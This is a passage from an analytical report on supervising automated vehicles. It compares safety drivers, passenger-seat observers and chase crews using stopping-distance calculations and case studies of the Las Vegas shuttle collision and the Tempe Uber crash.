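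Nobody on the call explained what the crews had been doing or why Tesla thought it could do without them. A shareholder had submitted a question about chase cars, but the moderator skipped it as already covered. Five days with a handful of cars can reveal a frequent fault, such as trouble at a particular junction, but that is far too short a period to reveal much about rare crashes.

Later evidence is consistent with Musk's account. The Road to Autonomy's *Field Report* describes one ride in March 2026, when the staff of a trade newsletter rode in an Austin robotaxi with nobody else aboard and reported that "there was no chase car". Business Recorder's *Tesla expands robotaxi service to Dallas, Houston* (2026) reports that Tesla announced its service in those cities in April with videos of cars that had nobody in the front seats. A chase car may still follow a car with empty front seats,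 as the January rides had shown.

The most vivid account of the crews, from Tomorrow's World Today, is also the least reliable. It says that two engineers in a battered Model Y followed 20 feet behind every Cybercab in Austin, watching laptops and controlling the Cybercab through a "kill switch". But Tesla's public service was using Model Ys at the time, not Cybercabs. At 30 mph, a car covers 20 feet in less than half a second, so a crew that close behind would risk hitting the robotaxi whenever it braked hard. The article also quotes Musk telling investors on the January call that the safety monitor was "a bottleneck" and that the Austin fleet could now "fly solo". Neither remark is in the MarketBeat transcript, and nobody on the call mentioned a kill switch.

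No published evidence proves that Tesla's chase crews had a control that could stop the car. They may well have had one, because Tesla could control its cars remotely and could have put the same equipment in a chase car. Until Tesla produces a log of a stop ordered from a chase car, a regulator should assume that those crews could watch the drive but not stop the car.

### Keeping the car in sight

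A self-driving vehicle blocks the chase crew's view of the road ahead of it, which is the part they most need to see, and larger vehicles block more. Nuro's R1 was a small robot that drove on 25 mph residential streets, and a crew in an ordinary car could probably see over or around much of it. A heavy truck's trailer blocks the view of a crew following behind.

TuSimple dealt with part of this problem by sending another truck five miles ahead to look for anything unusual on the road. At 65 mph, that gave more than four minutes' warning of debris or a closed lane, but no warning of a car that joined the motorway in between and cut in front of the self-driving truck.

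It is unclear how well TuSimple's rear crew could see the truck. Overdrive and FreightWaves both place the police half a mile behind and say only that the oversight vehicle was trailing. Tucson Weekly places TuSimple's van half a mile back, with an unmarked police vehicle behind it. If Tucson Weekly is right, the crew could have seen little more than tail lights in the dark, and any decision to stop the truck would have depended on the data the truck sent them.

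In a city, other traffic makes it hard to stay close. If the chase driver leaves a safe gap, someone will eventually pull into it, blocking the crew's view and leaving them unable to shield the car. If the driver closes the gap, the crew may run into the car when it stops. Traffic lights can also separate the two vehicles. The escort is of limited use unless the developer has decided what the self-driving car should do when this happens. It could pull over and wait when the crew reports that they have lost it. The developer can also make separation less likely by choosing routes with few lights.

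The chase driver also has to drive their own car. An Electrek reader pointed out that a lone person in the trailing car would have to supervise two cars, and that if both ran the same driving software, they might make the same mistake at the same moment. Operators can guard against these problems by adding a second person to the chase vehicle whose only job is to watch, and by having the driver steer by hand.

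### Koopman on remote safety operators

Koopman's Safe Autonomy post on remote safety operators, the people who supervise a test car from outside it, describes chase vehicles as an arrangement some teams use for vehicles carrying only cargo. Tesla's chase cars followed cars carrying paying passengers, and a late or clumsy stop is more dangerous for passengers than for cargo.

Koopman is concerned that people outside the car lose much of what a safety driver senses. They may have a restricted view, hear nothing and feel nothing of the road, so they can miss a siren, a burst tyre or an odd vibration. A chase crew is better off than an operator in an office because they can hear the siren and may see the tyre shred, but they still cannot feel the vibration. A designer can send the crew the car's camera feed and warnings from its tyre-pressure and vibration sensors, and have them drive with a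 window open.

Delay is another concern. Koopman warns that tenths or even hundredths of a second may separate a recovery from a crash. Designers can best address this by keeping the message simple, because a stop command can be a few bytes over a direct radio link, while remote driving needs a steady stream of video. Recording delay routinely also helps. In 2020, NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, exempted a later Nuro robot from some equipment rules, with reporting conditions set out in *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle*. If a remote operator had been in control within 30 seconds of a crash, Nuro had to report what the operator did and any technical problem that could have contributed, such as signal latency or a poor field of view. Every 90 days it also had to describe each remote takeover, even if there was no crash. A city could require the same reports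 from a chase crew.

The link may also fail completely. Koopman notes that buying service from two mobile companies offers less protection than it seems to, because both may use the same tower or send their traffic through the same bundle of fibre. Chase vehicles have an advantage because they are close enough for a direct radio link, which needs no tower. With the mobile network as a backup, a single fault is less likely to cut both connections, although local interference still might.

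Designers should still assume that the link will fail when the crew needs it. The usual solution is a heartbeat, a signal that the chase vehicle sends several times a second. If the car stops receiving it, the car begins to stop without waiting for a command. The designer has to choose a limit on how long the signal can be missing, short enough that the car doesn't keep driving when the crew can't stop it, but long enough that it doesn't stop in traffic at every brief dropout. May Mobility, another developer, told Senator Markey's office that its worst-case one-way delay was 500 milliseconds. On a link like that, a car with a 300-millisecond limit could stop because a signal was late, even though the link hadn't failed.

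Several developers told the senator's office that their cars already seek a minimal risk condition when they cannot reach their remote staff in time. The office objected that this assumes the car can get off the road safely without help. The same objection applies to a heartbeat, which guarantees that the car will try to stop but not that it will stop in a good place.

Koopman distinguishes sharply between jobs that a person outside the car can do and jobs that they probably can't. They can confirm that a flag-holder at roadworks is waving the car on, because a few seconds' delay does no serious harm. Driving at speed with a remote steering wheel is much harder to make safe. This suggests giving a chase crew a stop control for use at any speed, and limiting remote driving to walking pace, to move the car out of a junction or away from a fire station's exit.

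Companies also have a strong financial incentive to make one remote operator watch several vehicles, and sooner or later two of them will need help at once. A chase crew can follow only one car properly, which makes the arrangement expensive but also makes it harder to share a crew between cars. A permit can rule that out by requiring one crew for each self-driving car. Having the crew nearby also makes it easier to hold someone accountable. A police officer can walk over to a chase crew and give a sobriety test, but Koopman asks how an officer could test an operator hundreds of miles away, perhaps in another country.

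Koopman writes that machine-learning systems are notorious for false confidence, so relying on a car to ask for help when it needs it assumes the ability that the tests are meant to check. A chase crew that watches throughout the trip doesn't have to wait for the car to ask, but a crew with only a stop command still depends on the system being tested to stop the car.

Koopman recommends that a person supervise continuously until the car has shown that it can reach safety by itself. For a chase vehicle, that means giving the crew an emergency stop that has its own receiver and path to the brakes, and putting that stop through the same frozen-software test as an observer's button. If the car keeps going in that test, the crew cannot protect anyone from the failure they are most likely there to handle.

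## Calculating whether a stop comes in time

An emergency stop that passes the frozen-software test can still come too late. How late depends on the car's speed, the delay before it starts to brake and how hard it brakes. Anyone who has those three figures can check a company's claim with simple arithmetic.

### The formulas

During the delay the car keeps going at full speed and covers a distance of vt. It then needs a further v²/(2a) to brake to a standstill. The total stopping distance is

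**d = vt + v²/(2a)**

where v is the speed in metres per second, t is the total delay in seconds from the moment the hazard comes into view to the start of braking, and a is the deceleration in metres per second squared (m/s²). Highway engineers use the same formula, in other units, to decide how far ahead drivers must be able to see. It appears in the National Academies' *Sight Distance* (2025), a chapter of an American guide for road designers.

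If the obstacle is at a distance D that is shorter than d, the car hits it at a speed of

**u = √(v² − 2a(D − vt))**

If D is shorter than vt, the car hits the obstacle at full speed because braking has not begun.

Both formulas assume that the obstacle is stationary and that the automated driving system does not respond to it. The second assumption is right for judging an observer, who is needed only when the system does not brake.

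For a safety driver, t includes the time to see the hazard, decide to brake and move a foot. An observer also has to find a button, and the signal then has to reach the brakes. A chase crew may see the hazard later than either, and has to send the order by radio.

### Three people at 35 mph

In this example the car is travelling at 35 mph, or 15.65 m/s, and the obstacle is 41 metres away, which is just far enough for the safety driver to stop. The delays and braking rates are illustrative, not measurements from a robotaxi.

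| Who stops the car | Delay | Braking | Stopping distance | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | 1.5 s | 7 m/s² | 41 m | Stops in time |
| Observer, stop command | 1.8 s | 4 m/s² | 59 m | 27 mph |
| Observer, full braking | 1.8 s | 7 m/s² | 46 m | 18 mph |
| Chase crew, stop command | 2.5 s | 4 m/s² | 70 m | 34 mph |
| Chase crew, full braking | 2.5 s | 7 m/s² | 57 m | 33 mph |

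The observer with a stop command needs 18 metres more than the safety driver. The additional 0.3 seconds of delay accounts for less than 5 metres of that, and gentler braking for the other 13. A button that brakes at full force therefore helps the observer a great deal, but it does little for the chase crew in this example, because the car has covered 39 of the 41 metres before it begins to slow.

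Quick reactions can't make up for gentle braking. For the vehicle to stop within 41 metres at 4 m/s², the observer and the software together would have to take less than 0.7 seconds to respond. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Engineering and Technical Concepts* puts normal reaction times at about 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. An observer could respond faster only by pressing the button before the danger is certain, which would cause some unnecessary stops in traffic.

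### Replacing the guesses with published figures

The safety driver's figures are fairly well supported. A delay of 1.5 seconds is at the slow end of the highway agency's normal range, and FHWA states that most vehicles can brake at 0.7 g or better in an emergency, which is about 6.9 m/s². *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, includes a model of a careful and competent driver, with similar results. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and the brakes then take 0.6 seconds to build up to 0.774 g. Counting half of the build-up as delay, this driver stops from 35 mph in about 39 metres. However, the regulation applies to roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, so the modelled driver has less to watch for than a city driver.

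Drivers often brake less hard than their cars allow. When an obstacle surprises them on a good surface in good visibility, they react in 1.6 seconds and brake at 5.4 m/s² on average, according to the National Academies.

The 4 m/s² for a stop command comes from European rules. The EU's requirements for fully automated vehicles say occupants must have a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition. During the manoeuvre, the system should aim to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s² unless the car or its automation has failed severely. United Nations rules set the same target for lane-keeping systems and class any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed other parts of the EU rules but not this target.

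None of this binds a company in Texas, and Tesla has not published the deceleration of "Stop in Lane", which may be above or below 4 m/s². A control's name does not show how hard the car will brake either. In the remote-driving design described in *Trajectory Guidance* (2024), the operator can put the car into a state called "Emergency Stop", but the car responds with its own minimal risk manoeuvre. "Emergency Stop" is therefore a stop command, and a cautious inspector would enter 4 m/s² in the formula until a track test gives a better figure.

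With the National Academies' figures, the safety driver stops in 48 metres instead of 41. Even if the observer reacts just as fast and the button adds no delay, a car given a stop command would still be doing 18 mph when it reached an obstacle 48 metres away. So the observer's disadvantage doesn't depend on the extra 0.3 seconds, the least certain number in the example.

The safety driver's advantage in stopping distance depends on a dry road. On a slippery surface, the National Academies put drivers' average braking at 4.2 m/s², only slightly more than the stop command's target. Neither the safety driver nor the observer can brake hard there, so if both react in 1.6 seconds, the observer needs only about 1.5 metres more to stop.

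The chase crew's delay is the hardest to estimate. At 35 mph, every tenth of a second of radio delay adds 1.6 metres to the stopping distance. *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time* (2024) reports tests of a wireless emergency stop on an industrial testbed, where more than 99% of triggers took effect in under 99 milliseconds and the slowest took 113.5. A link this fast would add less than 2 metres, but on the road a bus or other vehicle may block the signal. *Athena* (2026), a paper on a tracked rescue robot, describes toggling the robot's remote stop a thousand times in each of five settings, including through a building wall. The delay was normally negligible compared with a person's reaction time, but in the worst case it was long enough to double that time.

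The larger unknown is how long a crew following the car takes to notice an error. The 2.5 seconds is a guess, because nobody appears to have published a measurement. A developer who wants a chase vehicle to count as a safeguard should measure the delay on a closed track, using a hazard the crew does not expect.

### What a lower speed changes

At 15 mph the safety driver stops in about 13 metres, the observer with a stop command in 18 and the chase crew in 22. If the obstacle is 41 metres away, as before, all three stop with at least 18 metres to spare.

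Neither car stops in time if something appears just 13 metres ahead, such as a child stepping out from between parked cars. The observer's car hits the child at 13 mph. The chase crew's car hits at the full 15 mph, because it reaches the child before the crew's order takes effect. Even with full braking, the observer's car would hit at 12 mph.

Delay matters more at low speed because the braking itself takes so little distance. In a design table from the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT), the distance covered before braking makes up 72% of the total stopping distance at 15 mph, 52% at 35 mph and 37% at 65 mph. A developer running slow shuttles therefore gains most from cutting the delay by keeping the stop button under the observer's thumb, while on faster roads it matters more how hard the car brakes once the button is pressed.

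A regulator can also solve the formula for speed to set a speed limit. Suppose a city accepts a safety driver at 35 mph, who can stop the car within 41 metres. With the illustrative delays, an observer using a stop command can stop it within that distance at up to about 27 mph, and a chase crew at just under 24 mph. If the control brakes at full force, the limits rise to about 32 mph for the observer and 27 mph for the chase crew. On those figures, the 30 mph cap on Cruise's cars in 2020 was reasonable if the switch braked hard, but a little too high if it sent a stop command.

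### Waiting to see whether the car will brake

The calculation so far is optimistic because it counts time from when the hazard comes into view. In practice, an observer with only a stop button usually waits to see whether the car reacts, so the count should start when the car would normally begin to brake.

If the car normally brakes at a gentle 2 m/s², it should begin braking 61 metres before a stationary obstacle when travelling at 35 mph. If an observer notices at that point that the car isn't braking, and the stop command takes effect 1.8 seconds later, the car stops with about 2 metres to spare. With a chase crew's delay of 2.5 seconds, the car hits the obstacle at 18 mph. But if the car normally brakes at 3 m/s², it should begin only 41 metres away, and even with the observer's 1.8-second delay it hits the obstacle at 27 mph.

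A developer can therefore make the observer more effective without changing the button, by having the car brake early and gently. A software update that makes the car drive more assertively and brake later leaves the observer less time to act, so a regulator should ask for a new calculation whenever the way the car brakes changes.

### Getting the figures from the log

An inspector can replace most of the guesses with three times from the log (the button press, the first braking and the standstill). The equipment delay is the time between the press and the first braking. The average deceleration is the speed when braking began divided by the time from then to the standstill. For example, a car that takes 3.9 seconds to stop from 35 mph has averaged 4 m/s². Only the person's share of the delay requires video, because the inspector has to find the frame in which the hazard first appears.

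Calculating whether a stop comes in time requires precise logs. Under the EU rules on EUR-Lex, the system must record when a minimal risk manoeuvre starts and when the car reaches a minimal risk condition, but the timestamps need only be accurate to within one second. At 35 mph a car covers nearly 16 metres in a second, which is most of the difference in stopping distance between the safety driver and the observer. A permit for a car with an observer or a chase vehicle should require timestamps accurate to hundredths of a second.

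### When stopping is the wrong response

Stopping sooner helps only if the danger is ahead of the car and the car can safely stay where it stops, and in several emergencies neither is true.

The National Academies warn road designers against relying on rapid braking, partly because it risks a rear-end crash. Suppose a robotaxi and the car behind it are both travelling at 35 mph, and the driver behind reacts in 1.6 seconds and brakes at 5.4 m/s². By the stopping formula, that driver needs a gap of 17 metres, or about 1.1 seconds of travel, if the robotaxi brakes at 4 m/s², and 30 metres if it brakes at 7 m/s². The full-force button that helps most with an obstacle ahead is therefore also the most likely to cause a collision from behind. A chase driver needs the same 30 metres, unless the crew ordered the stop and can brake at the same moment.

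A safety driver who sees a truck coming up too fast in the mirror can ease off the brake, speed up or move over, while an observer can only choose not to press the button.

When a robotaxi pulls into the oncoming lane to pass a parked van and a cyclist is approaching, both vehicles' movement closes the gap. At 15 mph, the observer's stop takes about 3.5 seconds. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s covers 17 metres in that time, nearly as far as the car travels, so they must start at least 35 metres apart for the car to be stationary when the cyclist reaches it. A stopped car is much better than a moving one, but it still blocks the cyclist's lane. If the oncoming vehicle is instead a loaded truck, its driver may not be able to stop, and the people in the robotaxi need it to return to its own lane.

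The observer who stopped a Tesla before a railway crossing in Austin pressed the button early enough. At 35 mph, with 0.3 seconds for the signal, a stop command brings the car to rest about 35 metres after the press. If the observer presses the button 30 metres before the rails, the car stops with its front 5 metres past the first rail. Without the press, the car would be across in about three seconds, provided the road beyond was clear. Observers need to know the last point at which to press the button before each crossing, and not press it after that. The developer can reduce the risk further by choosing a route with no crossings.

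A car blocking a fire engine has to move. A "Pull Over" command may be enough if the system can find a space, but in the Cruise case in San Francisco, pulling over blocked the fire engine. Getting into the driver's seat takes a while, and a car without a steering wheel needs another method. EU rules permit one that would suit a chase crew, in which someone on foot drives the car by remote control at up to 6 km/h, staying within 10 metres and keeping it in sight. At that speed the car moves 10 metres in six seconds, so most of the delay comes from parking the chase vehicle and walking over.

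If a person is under the car, it must stop at once and stay where it is. A car given a "Pull Over" command could drag the person along, as Cruise's robotaxi did in October 2023. An observer who has a control to stop the car in its lane can do nearly as much as a safety driver, as long as they know which button to press and can keep the car from moving again.

The EU rules offer limited protection on that last point. After a crash, the automated driving system may not resume normal operation until a check confirms that it is safe, but the system itself, an operator, or both may do the check. A system that has not detected the person underneath might well pass its own check. A permit can close this gap by requiring someone to get out and look before the car moves.

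### The Las Vegas shuttle collision

The best-documented case of an employee with a stop button but no steering is a minor collision in Las Vegas on 8 November 2017. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described it in *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada*, published in July 2019.

The shuttle, built by the French company Navya and operated by Keolis, was on its first day of carrying the public. It was carrying seven passengers and an attendant, and it had no steering wheel or pedals. Two emergency stop buttons on the wall cut the motor, applied three kinds of brake and switched on the hazard lights. The attendant needed a hand-held controller to drive the shuttle manually. The controller, which also worked the horn, was in a closed storage space at one end of the cabin.

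A delivery driver was backing a truck into an alley ahead of the shuttle. The shuttle's sensors detected the truck at 45 metres, and the shuttle began to slow at 30. Navya had programmed it to stop 3 metres from any obstacle. The shuttle was 3.1 metres from the truck and moving at about half a mile per hour when the attendant pressed the stop button as a precaution.

This was a complete success by the formula because the shuttle stopped in time, but the truck kept reversing. The attendant and the passengers waved, and the attendant struck the window with his palm. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tyre hit it. Nobody was hurt, and both vehicles went back into service.

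The truck driver told investigators that he saw the shuttle and assumed it would stop a reasonable distance away. He then looked in the other direction to let a pedestrian clear the alley, and by the time he turned back he had hit the shuttle. Police cited him for improper backing. The NTSB said the probable cause was his manoeuvre and his expectation that the shuttle would leave him enough room. The only contributing cause it listed was that the attendant was poorly placed to take over manually.

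The controller might not have prevented the collision. The attendant told investigators that he had considered switching to manual mode but had very little time, and that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which was also Keolis's policy. Eleven seconds is little time to fetch a controller, switch modes, check behind and reverse. But an attendant already holding the controller would have had plenty of time to sound the horn, which investigators singled out as what might have got the driver's attention. Keolis later told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available.

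Before the trial, Keolis assured NHTSA that trained drivers would be where they could take control if needed. The assurance was accurate about the equipment, since the shuttle had a manual mode and the attendant had trained on it. An inspector who boarded the shuttle and asked the attendant to sound the horn would have found the problem within a minute.

Navya could watch the shuttle live from its control centre in Lyon and could technically drive it from there, but never did because the network delay made remote driving unsafe.

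A chase vehicle might have helped, since its driver could have used the horn. But it might also have been parked just behind the shuttle, blocking the only space the shuttle could have backed into.

### Emergencies and what each person could do

The table assumes that the observer has a working stop control and that the chase crew can order a stop by radio. A crew without a radio control can act only by using their own car or getting out of it.

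| Emergency | Safety driver | Passenger-seat observer | Chase crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle ahead | Brakes hard or steers around it | Stops the car later, perhaps after hitting the obstacle at a lower speed | Probably acts too late, especially if the car hides the obstacle |
| Oncoming cyclist or vehicle after the car has changed lanes | Brakes and steers back | Stops the car, but in the other's path | Probably acts too late |
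| Vehicle approaching fast from behind | Eases off the brake, speeds up or moves over | Avoids pressing the button | Warns the other driver with lights, and may take the impact |
| Train approaching a crossing ahead | Stops short or drives clear | Stops short if there is still room | Needs to act earlier than the observer |
| Car stationary on the rails | Drives off | Gets everyone out | Helps people out on foot |
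| Fire engine blocked | Moves the car at once | Orders it to pull over, or changes seats | Moves the chase vehicle, then walks over and moves the car |
| Person under the car | Stops, stays put and gets out to look | Stops the car in its lane, keeps it there and gets out to look | Orders a stop in lane if they see the person, then helps on foot |
| Vehicle reversing into the stopped car | Sounds the horn and backs away | Waves, unless a horn or controller is within reach | Sounds their own horn and leaves room behind the car |
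| Driving software frozen | Brakes and steers | Stops the car only with an emergency stop | Stops the car only with a radio link that bypasses the software |

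## Choosing, training and supervising observers

The stopping calculations assume that the person with the button is watching the road. This becomes less likely as the car drives better, because it is hard to keep expecting a mistake from a car that has not made one for weeks.

### Why watching a reliable car is hard

Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth investigated the performance of radar operators. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer tick around a blank clock face and reported the occasional double jump. They missed more jumps as time went on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Underload on the Road*, a 2021 paper on partially automated driving, reviews research that found that most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes and that performance then levels off for the next 30 to 90. The decline is most likely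 when the task is undemanding and the signal is rare, as in an observer's job.

*Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, a 2020 paper on air traffic controllers, cites an experiment in which detection fell by 15% during 30 minutes of a monotonous task. People whose vigilance has dropped are also easily distracted and prone to drowsiness. According to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, a driver in this state is likely to stop monitoring and do something else. An observer who picks up a phone may be doing so partly because the job is monotonous, as well as from a lack of discipline.

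Results from driving experiments are less consistent. *Mind the road*, a 2025 simulator study, compared manual driving with partial automation while participants also had to respond to hazards. Neither the time elapsed nor the driving mode had a significant overall effect on response times, but responses slowed slightly over time under automation and stayed fairly stable in manual driving. Some earlier simulator studies found a clearer decline. The effect within one session may therefore be small, but a simulator session can't reproduce months of uneventful shifts.

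Over time, people come to trust a reliable machine and check it less, which researchers call automation complacency. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) cites evidence that drivers watch the road less even with ordinary driver assistance. In its 2019 report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, the NTSB reviewed research from aviation, air traffic control and other fields, and concluded that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. They do worse when failures are rare. Developers tend to move the employee out of the driver's seat only once failures have become rare, so observers have to monitor the system when monitoring is hardest.

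### How quickly people take over

Takeover time is the interval between an alert, or the start of a hazard, and the driver's first action. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, reports an average of 2.72 seconds, with means in individual studies from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which used 519 averages from an earlier meta-analysis, discarded the 19.79-second outlier because no other average exceeded 8.7 seconds.

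The closest match to safety drivers' work is a set of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, published in 2019. According to the 2025 review, the manufacturers' mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. This nearly fourfold difference could come from their drivers, their roads or when they start timing. Times in real cars can also differ substantially from times in simulators, according to the review.

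Average response times are a poor basis for a safety case because the slowest responses cause the harm. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that most of the literature reports means. It also cites work showing that a fast takeover is not necessarily safe, because the driver's mental load and grasp of the situation affect what happens next. A regulator should ask for the time within which 95% of an operator's observers press the button, measured from the moment the hazard appears.

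### Applying driver studies to the passenger seat

None of these studies tests a passenger-seat observer who can only press a stop button. The findings on attention probably apply well to observers, because they watch the same road for the same rare errors. Observers may find it harder to stay alert than safety drivers, who keep both hands near the wheel and sometimes drive manually.

Published takeover times apply less well to observers. Many experiments sound an alert, but an observer matters most when the automated driving system has missed something and therefore gives no alert. That makes the published times too short. On the other hand, many participants were busy with another task when the alert came, while an observer should already be watching, with a thumb on the button. These studies don't show which difference is larger. Using the 2.72-second average instead of the illustrative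 1.8 seconds would add about 14 metres to the observer's stopping distance at 35 mph.

The work of driving instructors with a second brake pedal is more similar, but learners make mistakes often enough to keep an instructor alert. The work of shuttle attendants is closer still. The attendant in Las Vegas pressed the button in time, though at half a mile per hour and on the service's first day with the public, when anyone would have been alert.

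A developer can get better evidence by testing its own observers on a closed track. It should let the car drive faultlessly for at least half an hour, then have it fail to brake for a dummy. A test in the first five minutes would come before most of the decline in the observer's vigilance.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber, the ride-hailing company, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo XC90 running Uber's own automated driving system, with a safety driver at the wheel. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 mph as it approached, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before impact from the car's data and the camera facing the driver:

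- **About 6 seconds:** The driver looked down towards her phone, at the bottom of the centre console.
- **5.6 seconds:** The system detected the woman about 350 feet ahead. It went on to classify her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and discarded her earlier positions at each change, so it never predicted her path correctly.
- **3.9 seconds:** The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver would have had the woman in view.
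- **1.2 seconds:** The system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second in such cases, in case the alarm was false or the driver took over.
- **About 1 second:** The driver looked up.
- **0.02 seconds:** She began to steer.

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Phone records showed that the driver's account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The driver had looked down for nearly a third of the trip, including 26.5 seconds straight on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road.

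The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. An observer with a stop command would have had less time. By the stopping formula, a driver at the end of the curve, 243 feet away, could have waited about 2.7 seconds before applying the car's full braking, while a stop command that brakes at 4 m/s² would have had to take effect within 1.3 seconds.

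Even a late stop might have saved the woman. Volvo simulated the crash with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during autonomous driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. Uber later fixed the interference and kept Volvo's system on. Any developer using an observer should also keep the base car's emergency braking on, since it works even when nobody is paying attention.

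The driver had four traffic violations in the ten years before the crash, the latest for speeding in April 2016, but Uber had never disciplined her. She had completed three weeks of training, which covered jaywalking pedestrians, and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. She was about 45 minutes into her driving duty when the crash happened, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue.

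### How Uber supervised its drivers

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Others included the pedestrian's impairment by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber had cameras facing its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rules. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy, according to NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, was to dismiss anyone who physically used a phone while operating a test vehicle. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the driver involved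 in the crash.

Checking would have taken very little work. If someone looks down for a third of a trip, a reviewer who looks at ten still images from random moments has a 98% chance of finding at least one that shows them looking down. One such image proves little, but the reviewer would find about three on average.

In autumn 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber also removed the second employee who had sat in the passenger seat, logging events on a laptop and calling out road signs. It gave the logging to the driver, on a tablet, so that it could run more cars. The NTSB pointed out that the driver had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Nobody else was in the car to spot a hazard she missed or remind her to do her job.

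The number of supervisors perhaps mattered less than what they did. Uber had 16 for its 254 drivers in Tempe, close to the benchmark of one to 15 in a 2026 lawsuit against Tesla by Javier Medrano, who managed safety operators in Houston until May 2025. According to IT之家's *被解雇的特斯拉FSD区域经理起诉前东家，直言Robotaxi是“移动的危险”* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Engadget article, Medrano alleges that he had to supervise 38 people. His duties included reviewing clips of their driving and riding with them every week. He also says he was asleep when an incident happened but had to handle it anyway, and gave an unsafe instruction that left an operator at a dangerous scene for an hour.

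These are allegations by a dismissed employee. *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* (Campbell, 2026) connects them with robotaxis, but Medrano stopped running the team before Tesla's Austin service opened. Still, the incident he describes suggests that whoever takes emergency calls from observers should be awake and on shift.

### Who the industry guidance covers

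Two documents set out good practice for test drivers, but neither was written for observers or chase crews. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's 2019 guideline is meant for people in the car who are responsible for safe oversight, which seems to include observers. But an observer doesn't fit the guideline's description of a test driver, who has a steering wheel and pedals, or of a co-driver, who assists the test driver.

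SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), known as J3018, incorporates material from the consortium's guideline. J3018 covers only test drivers inside the car and leaves out remote ones because too little was known about such testing "to provide even preliminary guidance". It therefore doesn't cover a chase crew with a stop button either.

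A company that puts an employee in the passenger seat can follow most of this advice, but training that person is not enough for the company to claim compliance. The table compares the guideline with Uber's practice before and after the crash.

| Choice | Uber before the crash | Uber from December 2018 | Consortium guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in the car | One | Two | At least two in early tests |
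| Breaks | 20 to 40 minutes after at most 4.5 hours | After 2 hours at most | 15 minutes every 2 hours |
| Limit on driving | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat | Company sets a written limit |
| Checks on attention | Recorded video, rarely reviewed | Live alerts and reports to a supervisor | Live alerts, or regular review of recordings |
| Phone ban | Part of a general booklet | Separate policy that each driver signs | Applies to driver and co-driver |

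Outsiders can check whether a company follows such rules. In December 2021 the consortium, AVSC, announced that the certification body TÜV SÜD had audited how Argo AI, a self-driving developer, selected, trained and supervised its test drivers. A city could ask for a similar audit of observers as a condition of its consent.

### Shifts and breaks

The consortium admits that there is no definitive research on shift limits for test drivers, and points to the hours that US regulators allow pilots, truck drivers and train crews. Those limits deal with tiredness but do little about a decline in attention that mostly happens in the first 15 minutes. No realistic limit would have ended the Tempe driver's shift before the crash.

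Uber's later limits of two hours at a stretch and four hours per shift are a reasonable starting point for an observer. Shorter spells would be better where the service allows them, for example with a few minutes out of the car between rides. The developer should base its stopping calculations on observers who have been watching for at least half an hour, since that is how they will normally be working.

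### One person or two

In a chase vehicle with a stop control, the passenger should hold the button. The driver and passenger can swap seats at each break to give both a change of task. They can write any notes later or record them by voice.

A second employee is harder to justify in a car with an observer, because that person takes up a passenger's seat and, like the observer, has no steering wheel. But an observer working alone has nobody to notice when their attention drifts, so the company needs another way to detect this.

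A second person can also make matters worse if each assumes that the other is watching. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends dividing the work clearly, leaving both people free to raise any concern, and limiting conversation to the safe operation of the car. The limit on conversation is hard to keep with curious riders in the back, so the company should tell riders before the trip that the observer can't chat.

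### Cameras on the observer

A camera that sounds a warning can prompt an observer to look back at the road during the trip, while recorded video helps only on later trips, and only if someone watches it. After the crash, Uber installed a camera that chimed and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver had looked away for several seconds.

A monitoring system built for drivers may need changes to work in the passenger seat. It has to recognise a face at a different angle, and it should check that the observer's hand is near the stop control instead of the steering wheel. The consortium advises companies to use mature monitoring technology, because they should not test the monitor and the car together on a public road.

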